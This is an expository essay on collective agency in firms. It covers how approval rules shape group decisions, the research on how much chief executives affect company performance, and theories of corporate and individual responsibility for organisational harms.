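Each manager alone would value the bet at 0. The lenient manager, for instance, gets an average utility of 5 from it, the same as from a project worth 0. But the firm treats the bet as a sure loss of 2.5 if both managers must approve it, and as a sure gain of about 4.4 if one approval is enough. The strict manager alone would take the bet if the chance of winning were above 58 percent, and the lenient one if it were above 25 percent. The firm would need at least 73 percent if both must approve, but only 11 percent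 if one approval is enough. On these figures, a firm can be more cautious or bolder than any of its managers.

The figures for the bet assume that the firm itself weighs the two possible results. Csaszar and Eklund derive the firm's utility from votes on projects with a single value, then average it over those results. If the managers instead vote on the bet as a whole, each using his or her own average, and the chance of winning is 65 percent, the lenient manager's average is 8 and the strict manager's is 4, so both approve about 98 percent of the time. The firm's derived utility, however, averages −4.25, which implies that it approves only about 1 percent of the time. At even odds, a vote on the bet is exactly as likely to approve it as a project worth 0, so the voting rule adds no caution about risk. The derived utility might still describe a firm in which a junior analyst screens bets,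 having learned from past votes which results the managers accept. Csaszar and Eklund suggest testing their model in a laboratory by measuring people's utilities and comparing them with the choices of the groups they form, and a bet with a 65 percent chance of winning would be a good one to include.

The simpler result doesn't depend on this assumption. A project worth 0 is approved less than 1 percent of the time if both managers must approve it, and more than 99 percent of the time if either can approve it alone. An observer who knew everything about the two managers but didn't know the rule could not predict whether the project would be approved.

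Decision rules can also make a firm appear to have a preference that none of its members hold. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one group prefers to hire theorists and the other prefers empirical researchers. If both groups must agree, only candidates somewhere in the middle have much chance, and even the best placed of them gets an offer only about 20 percent of the time. The department then appears to prefer moderate candidates, although neither group does. If one group's approval is enough, candidates at the two extremes do best.

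The calculations assume that the managers' errors are independent. If two managers each have a 50 percent chance of approving a project, it passes 25 percent of the time when both must approve it and 75 percent of the time when either one can approve it alone. But if they rely on the same consultant's report and always agree, it passes 50 percent of the time under either rule. Managers who work in the same office and have the same training probably make many of the same mistakes, so the approval rule would matter less for them than the model implies.

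Csaszar and Eklund also assume that each manager approves any project she thinks is good enough, and that nobody trades votes or turns down a good project to save money for a better one. When projects compete for one budget, there are more than two possible outcomes, and Moen's objection applies again. Moen could add that whoever decided both managers must sign has controlled every decision since. That may be true of a founder who still runs the firm, but it is a poor description of two managers who joined twenty years later and have never thought about why both must sign.

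### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group is an agent if modelling it as rationally pursuing a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after a change to its members or surroundings. They focus on groups of AI systems, but the definition applies to any group. Because anything can be described as an agent that doesn't care what happens, they also require an agent to respond to changes in its circumstances.

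A group can fail to act like a single agent even if its members want the same thing. Suppose two divisions of a firm each choose between an old technical standard and a new one, and both care only about the firm's profit. The profit is $1 million if both use the old standard, $2 million if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. A single agent would choose the new standard for both. But if both divisions now use the old one, neither has a reason to switch alone, so they may never switch. If each division expected the other to follow its lead, both would switch, and the pair would behave like one agent.

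Jørgensen and colleagues tried the test on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They wanted to know whether a much simpler model, with the five countries as its only agents, could predict the new levels. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences. They then tested the model on 500 other changes.

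| Voting rule | Error of the model with five agents | Error if one predicts no change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The rule behind the 95.0 percent guaranteed that countries would behave like single agents. Under that rule, each country picks the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility, and that total has the same mathematical form as the utility the researchers gave the country. The median vote is a better test because success wasn't guaranteed, and the model still removed nearly nine-tenths of the error.

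Under the random dictator rule, a group has no stable aims. Whoever is in charge pursues a definite goal, but the next person in charge has a different one. The model's predictions were slightly worse than a prediction of no change, even though the researchers had given it extra help with this rule. Some of the error was unavoidable because no model can predict a random draw.

Moen could accept all of these results. In the simulation, the citizens' preferences and the voting rule fully determine what each country does, and when citizens report honestly, the country's aims are just the sum of theirs. Moen allows that treating a group as an agent can be a useful fiction for predicting its behaviour, as when scholars of international relations say what a country wants. For Jørgensen and colleagues, a group is an agent if treating it as one gives useful predictions. So they and Moen could agree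 about how every group in the table behaves and still disagree about whether any of them is an agent. They would disagree about the facts only if members' strategic behaviour made the group too erratic for the simple model to predict.

### What a test on real firms would need

Few firms launch enough products for a test like this. A bank's loan committees would suit it better, because they make hundreds of similar decisions under a written rule. Suppose a bank has 200 committees of three people, who may approve a loan only if the borrower is likely to repay and the collateral is sound. Researchers could change the bonus of one randomly chosen member on each of 100 committees. They could then model each committee as a single agent, fit the model to some of the results, and see how well it predicts the rest.

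The single-agent model would need to be tested against a model based on the three members' own aims and the voting rule, not just against a prediction of no change, because nobody has a correct model of a real committee. In the simulation, the researchers knew that the model with 1,000 citizens was correct because they had built it, so the model with five countries could only be a simpler approximation. If the single-agent model predicted a committee's decisions about as well as the member-based model with much less information, that would be a good practical reason to treat the committee as an agent.

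Researchers would also need more than one kind of change. They can't infer from a single decision both how much a committee wants to lend and how much it fears losses, because many combinations of the two would lead to the same decision. Jørgensen and colleagues dealt with the same problem by assuming that their changes affected only one of two quantities in each country's utility. But a new bonus at a bank might affect both the desire to lend and the fear of losses, and it might also change what members tell each other. Members would also have to stay on their committees long enough for researchers to measure their aims.

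The same committees could provide the evidence on honesty that the dispute over strategic voting lacks. Before each meeting, every member would tell the researchers in confidence whether she thought the borrower would repay and whether the collateral was sound. Comparing these answers with her votes would show how often she misreports. The bank could randomly assign half of the committees to vote on the two conditions and the other half to vote directly on the loan. The researchers would then compare decisions on loans where a committee's private opinions split as the three executives' did. On Moen's account, committees will refuse those loans under either procedure if members care mainly about the decision, and approve them under either if members care mainly about the reasons. If members vote honestly on whatever they are asked, committees that vote on the conditions will approve the loans,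 and committees that vote on the loan itself will refuse them.

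## How much changes when the chief executive changes?

A new chief executive usually inherits the company's committees, voting rules, annual plan and most of its staff. If the company then starts to behave differently, the change of chief executive is an obvious possible explanation. Diamond (2026), in *Do CEOs actually matter?*, asks whether the board of a company that is doing badly should dismiss the chief executive, or whether a successor facing the same problems would do just as badly.

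Researchers have tried for more than fifty years to answer this by measuring the CEO effect, the share of variation in company results statistically associated with who is chief executive. Their estimates for American companies range from about 4 percent to nearly 30 percent, mostly because the researchers use different methods.

### Dividing up the variation in profit

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor started this line of research in 1972 with data on 13 industries over 20 years. Their method, variance decomposition, splits each company's result for each year into parts. Suppose a firm earns 11 percent on its assets in a year, 6 points above the average for all firms and years. It was a good year for firms in general, which accounts for 1 point. The firm's industry usually does 2 points better than others, and the firm usually does 1 point better than its industry. Over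 the current chief executive's tenure, the firm has done 1.5 points better than these factors predict. The remaining half point is unexplained.

The researcher does this for every firm and year and squares the steps, so that gains and losses don't cancel out. The chief executives' share of the variance is the sum of their squared steps divided by the sum of all the squared differences from the average. A chief executive who consistently does worse than expected adds as much to the CEO effect as one who consistently does better.

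In the American sample from Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick's 2007 study, the chief executive accounted for 13 percent of the variance in return on assets, compared with 4 percent for the year, 12 percent for the industry and 19 percent for the company. The other 52 percent was unexplained. In *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, Quigley and Hambrick (2015) treat these results as typical.

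These figures depend heavily on the order of the steps. Chief executives come last, so only what the year, industry and company leave unexplained is attributed to them. Diamond mentions that Procter & Gamble has been profitable for more than a century and a half. Even if that is because it keeps choosing good chief executives, the method attributes most of the effect to the company. When Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put chief executives first, the chief executives' share rose from 18 percent to 52.8 percent. Mackey (2008), in *The effect of CEOs on firm performance*, argued that earlier methods systematically understated chief executives' influence. Diamond reports her estimate of it as 29 percent, against 8 percent for the company and 6 percent for the industry.

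Quigley and Hambrick also examined whether the CEO effect had changed over time. They collected results for 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009, and divided the variance in return on assets separately for each twenty-year period.

| Share of variance | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
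| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

The chief executives' share doubled, and it also rose when Quigley and Hambrick used other measures of performance and another statistical method. In the 1950s Americans thought of chief executives as bland and interchangeable, and by the 1990s some were celebrities. Many scholars have attributed this growing attention to a naive romance of leadership, but Quigley and Hambrick suggest that chief executives may have received more attention because they had come to matter more.

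The share also varies between industries. Lieberson and O'Connor found a larger effect in industries that advertise heavily than in those that sell commodities. Diamond advises an ambitious young executive to run a perfume company rather than a public utility, where a regulator may set the prices. Dessein and Santos offer a theory of why in *Managerial Style and Attention*. In a complicated environment, managers have to choose what to pay attention to, and they choose what they already know about, so a small difference in expertise can lead to very different behaviour. In a simpler environment, managers divide their attention in a way that makes differences in expertise matter less.

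### How luck can look like leadership

In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza objected that much of the CEO effect was chance. Suppose that a roll of the dice decides each company's profit every year, and that every chief executive serves for five years. Some will get better rolls than others. The average of five independent rolls has a fifth of the variance of a single roll, so about a fifth of the total variance in profit will seem to be due to chief executives, even though none of them affected it.

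Taking out company effects first reduces the share of variance that chief executives appear to explain by chance. If each company has two chief executives in ten years, the company's ten-year average absorbs a tenth of the variance and the chief executives' averages absorb another tenth. The same arithmetic applies to Quigley and Graffin's sample of 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. Once every company has its own average, the chief executives add 2,228 more, which is 11 percent of the number of results. When Quigley and Graffin replaced the real profits with random numbers, they got a CEO effect of 11.0 percent.

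Fitza had done the same with his own sample. He measured a CEO effect of 17.7 percent with real profits and an average of 13.3 percent with random ones. He concluded that the part clearly distinguishable from chance is between 3.9 and 5.0 percent.

Quigley and Graffin replied that this subtracts too much, and they seem to be right. All of the variance in Fitza's random numbers is noise, but in real data much of it comes from lasting differences between companies and industries. In Quigley and Graffin's sample, 44.4 percent of the variance was unexplained. If that much is noise, it should add about 6 points to the CEO effect, not 11, which would leave about 12 of the 18 points they measured. Their own correction, which penalises a model for every extra category it uses, leaves 13.0 points.

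They preferred multilevel modelling, which estimates how much chief executives differ beyond what yearly noise alone would produce. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8 percent for the real profits and 0.1 percent for the random ones.

In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect was "almost indistinguishable" from luck whichever method he used. His original random numbers were independent from one year to the next, but luck in business often lasts. Quigley and Graffin themselves mention Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. A new chief executive might also inherit a product that sells well for years.

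Lasting luck makes a large difference to the dice example. If half of each year's luck carries over into the next, a five-year average captures about 45 percent of the variance instead of 20 percent. When each company has two chief executives over ten years, they then seem to account for about 18 percent of the variance after company effects, instead of 10 percent. Ordinary multilevel modelling doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last.

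Quigley and Graffin also argued that luck should cancel out over many chief executives, because it makes some talented ones look ordinary and some ordinary ones look talented. Luck does cancel out in the average, but if it is unrelated to ability, the variance researchers observe is the variance due to ability plus the variance due to luck, so luck makes the CEO effect look larger.

Noise probably explains some of the rise since the 1950s too, because the unexplained share doubled along with the CEO effect. If companies had two chief executives on average in each period, yearly noise would add about 2.6 points to the CEO effect in the first period and 5.5 points in the last. After subtracting this noise, the CEO effect would still have roughly doubled, from about 5 to about 10 percent, but it would have risen by 5 points rather than 8. Any change in how long luck lasts would also affect the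 measured rise.

Researchers can also deal with luck by testing whether knowing the chief executive helps to predict results they haven't used yet. If someone's good record was luck, there is no particular reason to expect it to continue. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, tried this with 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding the chief executive to the model's data about the firm did little to improve its predictions, and nearly a hundred variations on the model gave consistent results. This counts against large and steady differences between chief executives, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones, because a few years in office provide very little data for a model.

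*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) uses imaginary changes of leadership to measure how much of a chief executive's apparent effect is luck. The study covers all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. If a researcher sorts new chief executives into better and worse ones by their firms' results, the better ones will look good partly because they were lucky. So the economists also assigned imaginary changes of chief executive to randomly chosen firms with stable leadership, sorted them in the same way, and subtracted their apparent effect from that of the real changes. They estimated that a better chief executive raises a firm's performance by 3 percent and a worse one lowers it by 2 percent. These effects are modest, but most of Hungary's firms are far smaller than the companies in the American studies, and the economists assume that owners, not chief executives, make the strategic decisions.

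### Chief executives in hospital

Comparing a company before and after an ordinary change of chief executive is misleading, because boards tend to dismiss chief executives after bad years. If those years were bad luck, profits will probably recover under anyone, and the successor will get the credit. Researchers have therefore looked for events that boards didn't choose.

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used Danish registers to match the medical records of chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared each firm's results in years when its chief executive was in hospital with its results in other years under the same person. A ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

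Half a point is a lot for ten days, but people who go into hospital miss far more work than the days they spend there. Danish employees with no hospital stay missed seven days of work a year on average, while those who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier draft with fewer firms, found no clear effect from short stays. Firms earned 9.4 percent on their assets when the chief executive had not been in hospital, 9.6 percent after a one-day stay, and between 7.7 and 8.3 percent after stays of five days or more.

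The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital. This comparison helps separate the chief executive's own influence from the harm a firm could suffer by losing any experienced manager for a month or two. Effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing firms, and in family firms and firms without a board, where one person has more power.

Poor results might make a chief executive ill, rather than illness causing poor results, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress. The results were similar. They were also similar for the deadliest diseases alone, which matters because a chief executive might put off a minor operation until business is slow but is unlikely to delay treatment for a deadly disease. The effect also appeared in firms that kept the same chief executive afterwards.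 In an earlier paper, also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), Bennedsen and colleagues found that Danish firms did worse after a death in the chief executive's immediate family, which is hard to explain except by distraction or absence.

It is fairly clear that these firms need somebody to do the chief executive's job, but the hospital studies don't show that it matters who does it. A firm could suffer while its chief executive is away even if any replacement would have made the same decisions. The firms were mostly medium-sized, with average sales of about $25 million in the earlier draft, and a company with tens of thousands of staff may cope better with a month's absence.

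### Sudden deaths

A death forces a company to change its chief executive, so it is a better test of whether the person matters. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They concentrated on the 152 who died suddenly, from causes such as car crashes, plane crashes and heart attacks, because a long illness affects a company before the death.

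Over the four trading days around the announcement, share prices fell by an average of about 1 percent relative to the market, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Average profitability didn't clearly change in the following two years either. A 2013 study by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce looked at 109 deaths and also found no unusual changes in performance.

But individual share prices often moved far from the average. In a tenth of the cases the price fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 percent, compared with about 6 percent each way for the same companies in an ordinary four-day period. The price fell by 5.9 percent on average when founders under 59 died, but rose by 7 percent when founders over 65 died. Return on assets hardly changed on average, yet the typical change, up or down, was 1.3 percentage points larger than at similar companies whose chief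 executive lived. That is a considerable difference, since the median company Jenter and colleagues studied earned a 6 percent return.

Investors may overrate chief executives as much as anyone else does, so share price changes alone are weak evidence, but these changes predicted what happened later. Over three years, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than at similar companies among the third whose shares did worst on the news, and 5.7 points lower among the third whose shares did best. Some of this may reflect how fragile the companies already were, since investors would be right to sell shares in a struggling company that had just lost its chief executive, whoever he was. But fragility can't easily explain why other companies did better after a death.

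Jenter and colleagues point out that a chief executive's death should never raise a company's value if boards always have the best available person in the job for fair pay. When it does, the board has apparently kept someone who was wrong for the company or overpaid. They found that changes in pay explained little of the share price movements, so poor matches between executives and companies seem to be the main reason. An old founder whom nobody can remove has a great deal of individual influence, even if it consists mostly of stopping others from changing things.

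The effect of an executive's death also depends on who is available to take over. Jenter and colleagues cite a study of Italian firms by Sauvagnat and Schivardi, which found that executives' deaths hurt performance only where the local labour market was thin. A company that can easily hire somebody similar may carry on much as before.

### Debt, research spending and managerial style

Profit depends on many things a chief executive can't control, such as exchange rates and competitors' mistakes. Managers have more direct control over how much the company borrows or spends on research, so one might expect their influence to be clearer there.

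Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers who moved from one company to another. For example, a company might normally borrow 20 percent of the value of its assets, but 30 percent while a certain manager is there. If she then moves to a company that normally borrows 40 percent, and its borrowing rises to 50 percent, she seems to add 10 percentage points at both companies. Economists call this a manager fixed effect. Bertrand and Schoar found such effects for a wide range of investment, financial and organisational decisions, and concluded that managers have distinct styles.

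The most common objection is that the second company may have hired her because its directors already wanted more debt. Upper echelons research faces the same objection, and the 2012 draft of the Danish hospital study raises it. The borrowing figures cannot show whether this happened.

A more basic problem is that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results in a larger sample. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried again and found generally weaker effects than the original study. They then randomly shuffled managers' periods at their companies, crediting people with years in which they hadn't been in charge, and the results were generally just as strong. This is probably because borrowing and research budgets change slowly, so almost any run of consecutive years at a company will look distinctive, just as lasting luck makes a chief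 executive's profits look distinctive.

Labour economists have a similar problem when they try to separate the effects of workers and firms on wages. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) warns that noise in the estimates for each person and firm distorts the shares of wage variance attributed to them, and describes ways to correct for it. The estimates are especially poor when few people change employers, and chief executives rarely do. Jenter and Cziraki report in *The Market for CEOs* that only 3 percent of chief executive appointments at large American companies go to someone who is currently running another company.

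Some researchers still find evidence that managers have a personal style. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, report that managers who change companies affect how exposed each company is to movements in the whole market. They also track people who move, so their result would be more convincing if randomly reassigning the managers in the data made it disappear. Jenter and colleagues avoid this problem by studying sudden deaths, after which they found unusually large changes in dividends, cash holdings and sales growth. Changes in investment, research spending and borrowing were not clearly larger than usual. So at least some new chief executives change what their companies do, but there is little good evidence that they carry a recognisable style from one company to the next.

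### Similar people chosen by the same boards

All these studies compare chief executives with each other, so they can detect only the ways in which chief executives differ. Suppose everyone a board might realistically appoint would approve a particular product launch. The measured effect of replacing the chief executive would then be zero, even though the launch needed the chief executive's approval and someone with a different outlook would have refused it.

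Boards choose from a narrow range of candidates. Jenter and Cziraki found that more than 80 percent of new chief executives at large American companies were current or former employees or directors, and that boards already knew more than 90 percent of them. This doesn't seem to be changing much. According to PwC's *Today's CEOs*, only 20 percent of the chief executives S&P 500 companies appointed over the past decade were outsiders. Diamond adds that companies soon remove chief executives who are plainly bad at the job and that very good ones are rare, so most of those in office at any time may be merely competent. If so, moving them around at random would have little effect on profits.

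It is unclear whether a small CEO effect of this kind supports the structural explanation. By List and Spiekermann's test it does, since the launch would have gone ahead under any of the likely candidates. But the candidates are alike because directors chose them, so an individualist can say that the appointments committee made the important decisions. Testing this would require studying what happens when the directors change, which most research on chief executives doesn't do.

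### Shares of variance and causes

The share of variance attributed to chief executives also depends on how much everything else varies, so it isn't their share of the credit. Suppose differences between chief executives typically move return on assets by 2 points, a variance of 4. In a calm industry, where everything else adds a variance of 12, their share is 25 percent. In a turbulent industry, where everything else adds 36, it is 10 percent, even though chief executives have the same effect on profits in both.

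The reverse happened in America between the 1950s and the 2000s. The CEO effect's share of the variation in return on assets doubled, but profits also became far more spread out across companies. The typical difference that Quigley and Hambrick's method attributes to a chief executive grew from about 1 to about 4.6 percentage points of return on assets. Part of that is certainly noise, but the percentage shares alone would hide most of the change.

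Often there is no correct way to divide the credit. If a launch requires both a chief executive willing to approve it and a factory able to make the product, asking what percentage of the launch was due to the chief executive makes no more sense than asking what percentage of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Variance decomposition will still give an answer, but the answer depends on how much chief executives and factories differ in the sample. If every factory in the industry is ready and half the chief executives are timid, it will attribute nearly everything to chief executives. The result reverses if all the chief executives are bold and half the factories are behind schedule.

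### A new chief executive or a new faction?

Even a large, real effect of changing the chief executive may not be due to the individual. If Fligstein is right about how departments win the top job, the arrival of a president from finance means that the finance department has prevailed, and it might have pushed through the same changes under any president it chose.

New chief executives also bring in their own people. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) estimates how much of the variance in company results is attributable to each group, using data on 2,687 American chief executives and 11,501 other top managers. The other managers had less effect than the chief executives, but those newly appointed by a chief executive had a large effect. Most of the studies above count these appointees' contribution as the chief executive's.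 It may be fair to credit her for choosing them, but less so if the directors or a faction that backed her insisted on the appointments.

The effects of a change of owner can also be mistaken for those of a new chief executive. Koren and Telegdy (2024) dealt with this by comparing Hungarian firms that foreigners had bought, according to the kind of chief executive each had. At firms run by an expatriate, productivity grew by 13 percent and sales by 95 percent. Since all of the firms had foreign owners, foreign ownership alone can't explain why some did better than others. But owners may send expatriates to the firms for which they have the biggest plans, and those plans could explain some of the difference.

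To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the chief executive and the rest of the top team independently. A group that owns 400 similar subsidiaries, such as a large hotel chain, could do this by drawing lots.

| | Other top managers stay | Other top managers change |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive stays | 100 subsidiaries | 100 subsidiaries |
| Chief executive changes | 100 subsidiaries | 100 subsidiaries |

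The group would take half of the new chief executives from its usual shortlist and half from capable people with quite different careers. After three years it would move each one to another subsidiary, again by lot.

If policies changed whenever the chief executive did, whether or not the old team stayed, and the same changes followed her to the next subsidiary, most of the change would be due to her. Luck and the board's own plans couldn't explain it, because she would have been assigned to subsidiaries by lot. If policies changed only when the whole team did, a group of allies would be a better explanation than the chief executive alone. If candidates from the usual shortlist changed nothing and unusual candidates changed a great deal, chief executives would have influence that isn't visible under ordinary recruitment. If a subsidiary carried on as before under every combination of chief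 executive and team, the most likely reason would be its routines or its market.

Heads of subsidiaries have less freedom than the chief executive of an independent company, so the results might not apply to a company like Intel. No independent company's board would agree to choose its chief executive at random. Sudden deaths are the nearest substitute, provided that researchers know beforehand who belonged to which faction and whom the board had named to take over in an emergency. They could then compare companies by whether the designated successor came from the dead chief executive's faction or a rival one. Jenter and colleagues found only 152 sudden deaths in 33 years, and few boards are likely to have named a rival, so collecting enough cases would take a long time.

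## Who is responsible when a corporation does wrong?

Researchers can't say with much confidence how far a company's results depend on its chief executive, but people harmed by a company still want to know whom to blame. Suppose the firm launches its product in October and the battery overheats, burning several customers. An engineer had recorded high temperatures in tests, but they were within the permitted limit. A buyer had switched to a cheaper battery that met the specification. A manager had cut the final tests from six weeks to four because shops were expecting stock. Executive A had voted for the launch after reading a one-page summary that didn't mention temperature. None of them acted much worse than office workers commonly do, and none knew enough to foresee the burns.

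### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and he thought both distort what responsibility means. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) defends the view that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

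People can still be blamed for a good deal under this test, because the usual excuses are weaker than they sound. Thompson (2017) examines several of them in *Designing Responsibility*. The manager who cut the tests may say that anyone else in her job would have done the same. That may be true, but if it excused her, it would also excuse anyone who had cut them in her place, and nobody could ever be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been needed for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If any manager would have cut the tests, List and Spiekermann would look for a higher-level explanation, but the manager who actually cut them is still responsible for doing so.

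Executive A may say that she didn't know about the battery. Thompson thinks she is still responsible, even if she didn't foresee that particular fault, because she should have known that staff in a hurry are likely to make mistakes of this kind. The manager may say that she had no choice, but this usually means that she didn't choose her options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, still decides what to do. The manager could have told the executives that the tests were shorter than planned.

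Describing the outcome precisely also helps in assigning responsibility. One person is clearly responsible for shortening the tests without telling anyone, though perhaps nobody is responsible for "the burns".

Even so, Thompson accepts that after we have blamed each person as much as is fair, the total often seems far too small for the harm. For example, four people may each deserve a reprimand, but their combined blame doesn't equal that of one person who deserves prison.

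### Whether the company must answer for itself

Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) argues that companies should be held responsible because blaming individuals alone can leave some of the blame unassigned. One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut. Managers ashore had turned down captains' requests for such lights. The official inquiry blamed a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom of the company, but no court convicted anyone.

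Pettit thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions. It faces a choice between better and worse options, it can understand and judge which is better, and it has enough control to act on that judgement. A company can meet the second by putting questions of right and wrong on its agenda, as it does with questions of cost.

The third condition is harder, because employees carry out everything a company does. Pettit compares this to a sealed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. One molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange its work so that somebody will do a certain thing, whoever is on duty. He concludes that the company and the employee can both be responsible, so blaming the company doesn't excuse the employee. He also warns that if companies couldn't be held responsible,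 people could deliberately organise themselves to profit from a harm for which nobody is to blame.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts Pettit's claim that companies are fit to be blamed, but argues that morally blaming them achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the values of a liberal society. Thompson makes the related point that we can fine an organisation, condemn its conduct and make it pay compensation whether or not it is a moral agent. This seems right about compensation, but it is less clear that a fine has the same effect if everyone regards it as a price rather than a punishment.

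Moen (2024) argues in *Against Corporate Responsibility* that there is no shortfall, because members can be fully responsible even for a decision that few or none of them support. In Moen's view, members control what the group decides because they can vote strategically, and so they are responsible for what it does.

This is convincing for a board or committee. If B and C each knew that their one vote could stop the launch, they can't blame the procedure. It is much less convincing for the battery, because the engineer, the buyer and the manager weren't voting on anything together, and none of them could have used a strategy against a danger they hadn't noticed. Pettit's argument is strongest in cases like the battery, where the harm comes from the way a company arranges many people's work, and weakest when a few well-informed people made the decision, because the company's guilt then adds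 little to theirs.

There are also positions in between. Altner and Rachar (2024) describe the philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer's argument that we can hold companies responsible without believing that they have mental states, in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency. On her view, both the corporate structure and the members who act in their roles within it can bear responsibility. Another contributor, Carol Gould, doubts that companies can really be moral agents while the law gives power over them to shareholders and senior managers.

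### When nobody could have prevented it

Philosophers and computer scientists call a harm for which no agent is responsible a responsibility gap. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses an example to show that whether there is a gap can depend on who controls which decisions. Three factories must each dump one load of waste in a lake. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. Fish die in any lake that receives two loads. The factories' managers choose in turn, and each can see the earlier choices.

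Mohsen and Naumov call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm no matter what the other agents did.

| First two choices | What the third manager can do | Who is responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Save all the fish by choosing C | The third manager |
| A, then C | Nothing | Nobody |
| B, then B | Nothing | Nobody |
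| B, then C | Save all the fish by choosing A | The third manager |

In the second row, the second manager made the deaths unavoidable by choosing C. He isn't responsible on this definition, because even if he had chosen B, the third manager might have chosen A and killed the fish. Many people would still blame him, and Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that another kind of responsibility covers him.

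If one company takes over the second and third factories, it can send its two loads to the two remaining lakes whatever the first manager does. The company is therefore responsible whenever fish die, and the gap disappears. If it took over the first and second factories instead, the gap would remain, because the third manager could still spoil any plan.

Pettit could take this as support, because the merged company has a power that neither factory manager has. But it has this power only if somebody inside it can give instructions to both factories. If the managers are left to decide separately, the gap reappears inside the company, and an individualist would blame whoever left them to do so.

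### Bad apples and bad barrels

How much blame an organisation deserves depends partly on whether it makes its members behave worse. Business ethics researchers distinguish bad apples, meaning dishonest people, from bad barrels, meaning organisations that encourage dishonesty. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined 136 studies of why people make unethical choices at work, covering nearly 44,000 participants. They added a third category, bad cases, for features of the decision itself, such as how much harm it would do.

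They found evidence for all three. People made more unethical choices if they were manipulative, thought that right and wrong depend on the situation, or worked where everyone looked out only for themselves. They made fewer where people cared about each other or took rules seriously. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but enforcing one did.

Most of the correlations were modest, roughly between 0.1 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in people's choices, so neither a person's character nor the workplace comes close to explaining those choices fully. Many of the studies also asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation, which may not be what they do when a real bonus is at stake. And someone who calls her workplace selfish may be describing her own attitude, so some of the evidence about workplaces could really be about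 the individuals in them.

Later work on American financial advisers avoids these problems by using records of actual misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about 7 percent of advisers had such a record, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. This suggests that some individuals are prone to misconduct, but the firm seems to matter too. At some of the largest firms more than 15 percent of advisers had a record, and many advisers who lost their jobs for misconduct soon found work at another firm. Firms that tolerate offenders may attract them, turn other advisers into offenders, or both.

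Misconduct may cluster among financial advisers because colleagues influence each other or because similar people choose to work together. Mergers help to separate these explanations because they give advisers new colleagues they didn't choose. In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), Dimmock, Gerken and Graham compared branches of the same merging firms. They found that advisers were about 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues included someone with a history of it.

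Suppose that 1 percent of advisers would normally offend in a given year. In a firm with 10,000 advisers, an effect of this size on all of them would raise the number of offenders from 100 to 137. The way the firm mixes its staff would explain the 37 extra cases, which supports blaming whoever runs the firm and gives its owners good reason to change the practice. But the other 9,863 advisers in the same offices would not have offended, so their colleagues' influence is a poor excuse for those who did.

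### How courts find a guilty mind in a company

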